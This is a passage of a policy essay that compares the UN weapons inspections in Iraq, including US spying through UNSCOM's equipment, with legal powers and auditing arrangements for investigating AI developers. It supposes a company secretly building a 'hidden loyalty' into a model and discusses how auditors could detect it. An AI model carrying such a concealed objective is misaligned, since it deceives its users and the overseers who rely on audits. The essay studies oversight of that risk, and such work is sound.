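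The second operation was harder to defend. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explains that the antennas picked up messages unrelated to forbidden weapons between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas, and Annan, Butler and Ekéus denied knowing of such an operation. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept the operation secret from UNSCOM.

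According to IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1999), Scott Ritter claimed that as many as nine CIA officials had worked with UNSCOM during a coup plot against Saddam. The claim rests mainly on his own account.

### Was Iraq's complaint fair?

Iraq had said for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for its enemies, and it was partly right. According to the newspaper reports, the intercepted messages had helped Washington choose targets for the December bombing. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) lists Saddam's sleeping quarters among the main targets on the first night. Even a government with no banned weapons would have had good reason to keep such inspectors away from its leader's guards.

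The American defense was that the same units guarded both Saddam and the weapons, so nobody could spy on one without spying on the other. That was true of the units that hid the weapons in 1991. It explains why inspectors might overhear Saddam's security arrangements, but it doesn't justify keeping that material for other uses, or the hidden antennas.

The spying also cannot excuse Iraq's original deception, because Iraq filed its false declarations in April 1991, five years before the eavesdropping began. The complaint is more persuasive about the confrontations of 1996 to 1998, when inspectors were searching security sites and some of what they learned went to a government that wanted Saddam gone.

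Iraq also complained that the inspections were an excuse to keep the sanctions in place forever, and Albright's speech gave it grounds for saying so. UNMOVIC later concluded that an inspection agency must both be and appear completely independent, because the inspected party may fear that someone will misuse inspections to keep it permanently weak.

### The redesign

The Council asked a panel of 20 experts under Celso Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat, how to restart inspections. Although 14 of the panel's members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, its report, published in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), recommended changing much of how UNSCOM had worked.

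| Problem at UNSCOM | The panel's remedy | What UNMOVIC did |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lent and paid the staff | Employ staff directly wherever possible | Hired nearly all staff on UN contracts |
| Governments supplied the equipment | Buy it independently | Bought most of its own, and commercial satellite images |
| Intelligence went back to governments | Let it flow one way only | Accepted information but gave none back |
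| Oversight was informal | Set up a commission that could also hear Iraq's complaints | A College of Commissioners met every quarter |

The one-way rule had an exception, because inspectors sometimes have to ask a government what its information means. Even a question can reveal what they have found. The panel allowed such conversations only to clarify information and assess it better.

UNMOVIC kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. It still accepted free flights by American and French surveillance aircraft, but it could check their pictures against satellite images it had bought itself. By 2003 commercial images could show details as small as 60 centimeters across.

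The panel admitted that even the best system was useless unless Iraq accepted it, and left the Council to work out how to secure that acceptance. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until late 2002, when an invasion looked likely. UNMOVIC was independent, but that could not make governments act on its findings. The United States and Britain invaded even though it had reported no hidden stockpiles.

### What the law allows at an AI developer

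Three US states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, but only California's is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53, which also contains the whistleblower rules for AI staff, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes, including changes by insiders. This nearly addresses the problem of a hidden loyalty, although a chief executive could argue that any change they order is authorized. Developers also may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

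New York's act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are small for the companies involved, because both laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that.

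Illinois goes further. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful the audits are against a dishonest company will depend on what the auditors can demand. A private auditor can't force its way into a building or a server, and a company can prepare for an annual visit.

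The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can request access through a programming interface, which lets evaluators query the model, or through other technical means, including the source code. The Act does not mention the model's weights, though its wording may cover them. The Commission must give its reasons and set a period for access, so the company gets advance warning.

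The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. It can also order the company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would probably worry the company more than a fine.

| Law | Unannounced entry | Seizure | Staff interviews | Access to weights | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
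| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation of the act |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violating the act |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | No | No | Depends on the terms of the audit | Depends on the terms of the audit | Skipping the audit would violate the act |
| EU AI Act, model evaluations | No | No | No | Possibly | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

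The EU's product-safety rules also allow unannounced inspections, and the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the same powers over an AI system, such as a chatbot, if one company made both the system and the model behind it. In principle, the office could use these powers at a developer's European premises, though not at offices in San Francisco, and only to check whether the system complies with the rules that apply to it.

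An auditor with access only to the model would also miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

In the United States, older legal powers fill some of these gaps. A state attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a court can punish a company that refuses. But a subpoena warns the company, and for a surprise search prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant and good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Building a secret loyalty into a model is not obviously a crime in itself, though it might be fraud if the company sold the model as impartial.

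A future law could make surprise visits easier by letting AI inspectors visit developers chosen at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation. US workplace safety inspectors already have a similar power. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that they need a warrant if an employer turns them away, but a judge can issue one without evidence of a particular violation if the workplace was chosen under a neutral plan.

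### Amodei's proposals and the objections

The companies have so far promised more than the law requires. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

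In November, Anthropic's chief executive asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

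Giving evaluators a legal right to be there would be a big improvement on inviting them, because an executive could not simply end their visit. But the proposals are mainly about dangerous models, and an executive who was hiding something could still try to control what the evaluators saw.

Some critics object to who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also favored regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

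Others oppose the rules themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the fears about AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The plan was also generally received without enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

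The worry about capture is reasonable, since a leading company may be able to comply with rules that would slow its rivals down. That is a good reason to have someone else write the details, but it doesn't make a good case for leaving safety to developers, at least when it comes to hidden loyalties, because the person responsible for checking for one might be the person who ordered it.

### Who pays and appoints the auditor?

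Anthropic chose the evaluators who now work inside it, including the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no settled system existed for funding it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

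Another is METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR will publish its results, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. There are good reasons for this, such as withholding details that would help an attacker. But in an investigation of the company's leaders, someone else would have to decide what counts as sensitive.

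Some of the best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors working under these rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

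The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Rechecking would also be harder at an AI company, because no instrument measures a hidden loyalty. Planting harmless objectives in some models could serve a similar purpose.

A fund for AI audits could work like UNSCOM's share of Iraq's oil money. Every large developer would pay a fixed levy, and a body that none of them controlled would choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor would not lose the next contract for reporting something embarrassing. The levy would need to be compulsory, because a company that could withdraw its money could threaten to do so.

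Company accounting offers a partial solution. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, a 2002 US law made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, and barred the auditor from selling that company most kinds of consulting. AI developers could adopt both rules quickly, but the rules would not help much if the chief executive was under suspicion and also controlled the board.

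### When the government has its own interests

A government can protect a company it depends on. If its army or tax office used the company's model every day, officials might not want to learn that they had to switch it off. Allies have similarly protected each other from weapons inspectors. In 2021, the chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but stricter action stalled in the Security Council, where Syria had the support of Russia, which holds a veto (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

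In a worse case, the hidden loyalty could serve the head of the government, and inspectors who answered to that person would have a strong incentive to find nothing. This is a reason to have several authorities with separate powers. A president who protected a developer could not easily stop California's attorney general or the European Commission from asking questions, though both currently have less access than a thorough investigation would need.

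The opposite danger is that a government would use the audit for its own purposes, as the United States used UNSCOM. Officials might want a copy of the weights, a list of the company's foreign customers, or an excuse to punish an executive who had criticized them. A company that feared this could refuse access even if it had done nothing wrong.

The Amorim panel's remedies would help here. Auditors could accept tips from intelligence agencies but pass nothing back except their findings on the question they were investigating. They should also use their own equipment, or at least have independent specialists take apart anything supplied by others before using it, because UNSCOM apparently never noticed the antennas in its equipment. The company should be able to complain to a judge or a supervisory board, but the inspection should continue in the meantime so that a complaint can't delay it.

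### Auditing a client who lies

Unlike most researchers who write about AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues consider the possibility that the client lies. The lowest of their four levels of assurance is a limited audit over a fixed period, which relies heavily on what the company provides. The highest requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lower levels for now, partly because nobody yet has all the technology the highest level needs.

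That order makes sense for routine audits, but if serious suspicion arises before the technology is ready, an investigator would have to rely on legal powers and on records held outside the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking unresolved concerns to a government body, which would help only if that body could compel answers.

Auditors would also need to keep their findings separate from the decision about how to respond. Hatt warns technical staff against exaggerating a threat, or their own certainty, to influence politicians. Once they do, he argues, everyone starts adjusting for everyone else's exaggeration. An auditor who thinks a company is probably guilty should report the probability and the evidence, even if a stronger statement would be more likely to prompt action.

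Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an AI inspectorate would need access and credibility, but that neither would settle how to deal with someone who refuses to follow the rules. He notes that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran's nuclear program, yet bombs were still falling on the country.

A regulator could prepare for this by agreeing on small consequences in advance. If a developer refused to hand over a training file, the regulator might stop it from releasing new models until it handed the file over, but leave its existing ones on sale. The developer could then get something back each time it answered a question honestly, as Hatt wished Iraq could have done. The regulator could still have a model withdrawn altogether, but auditors would not have to choose between that and a fine the company would hardly notice.
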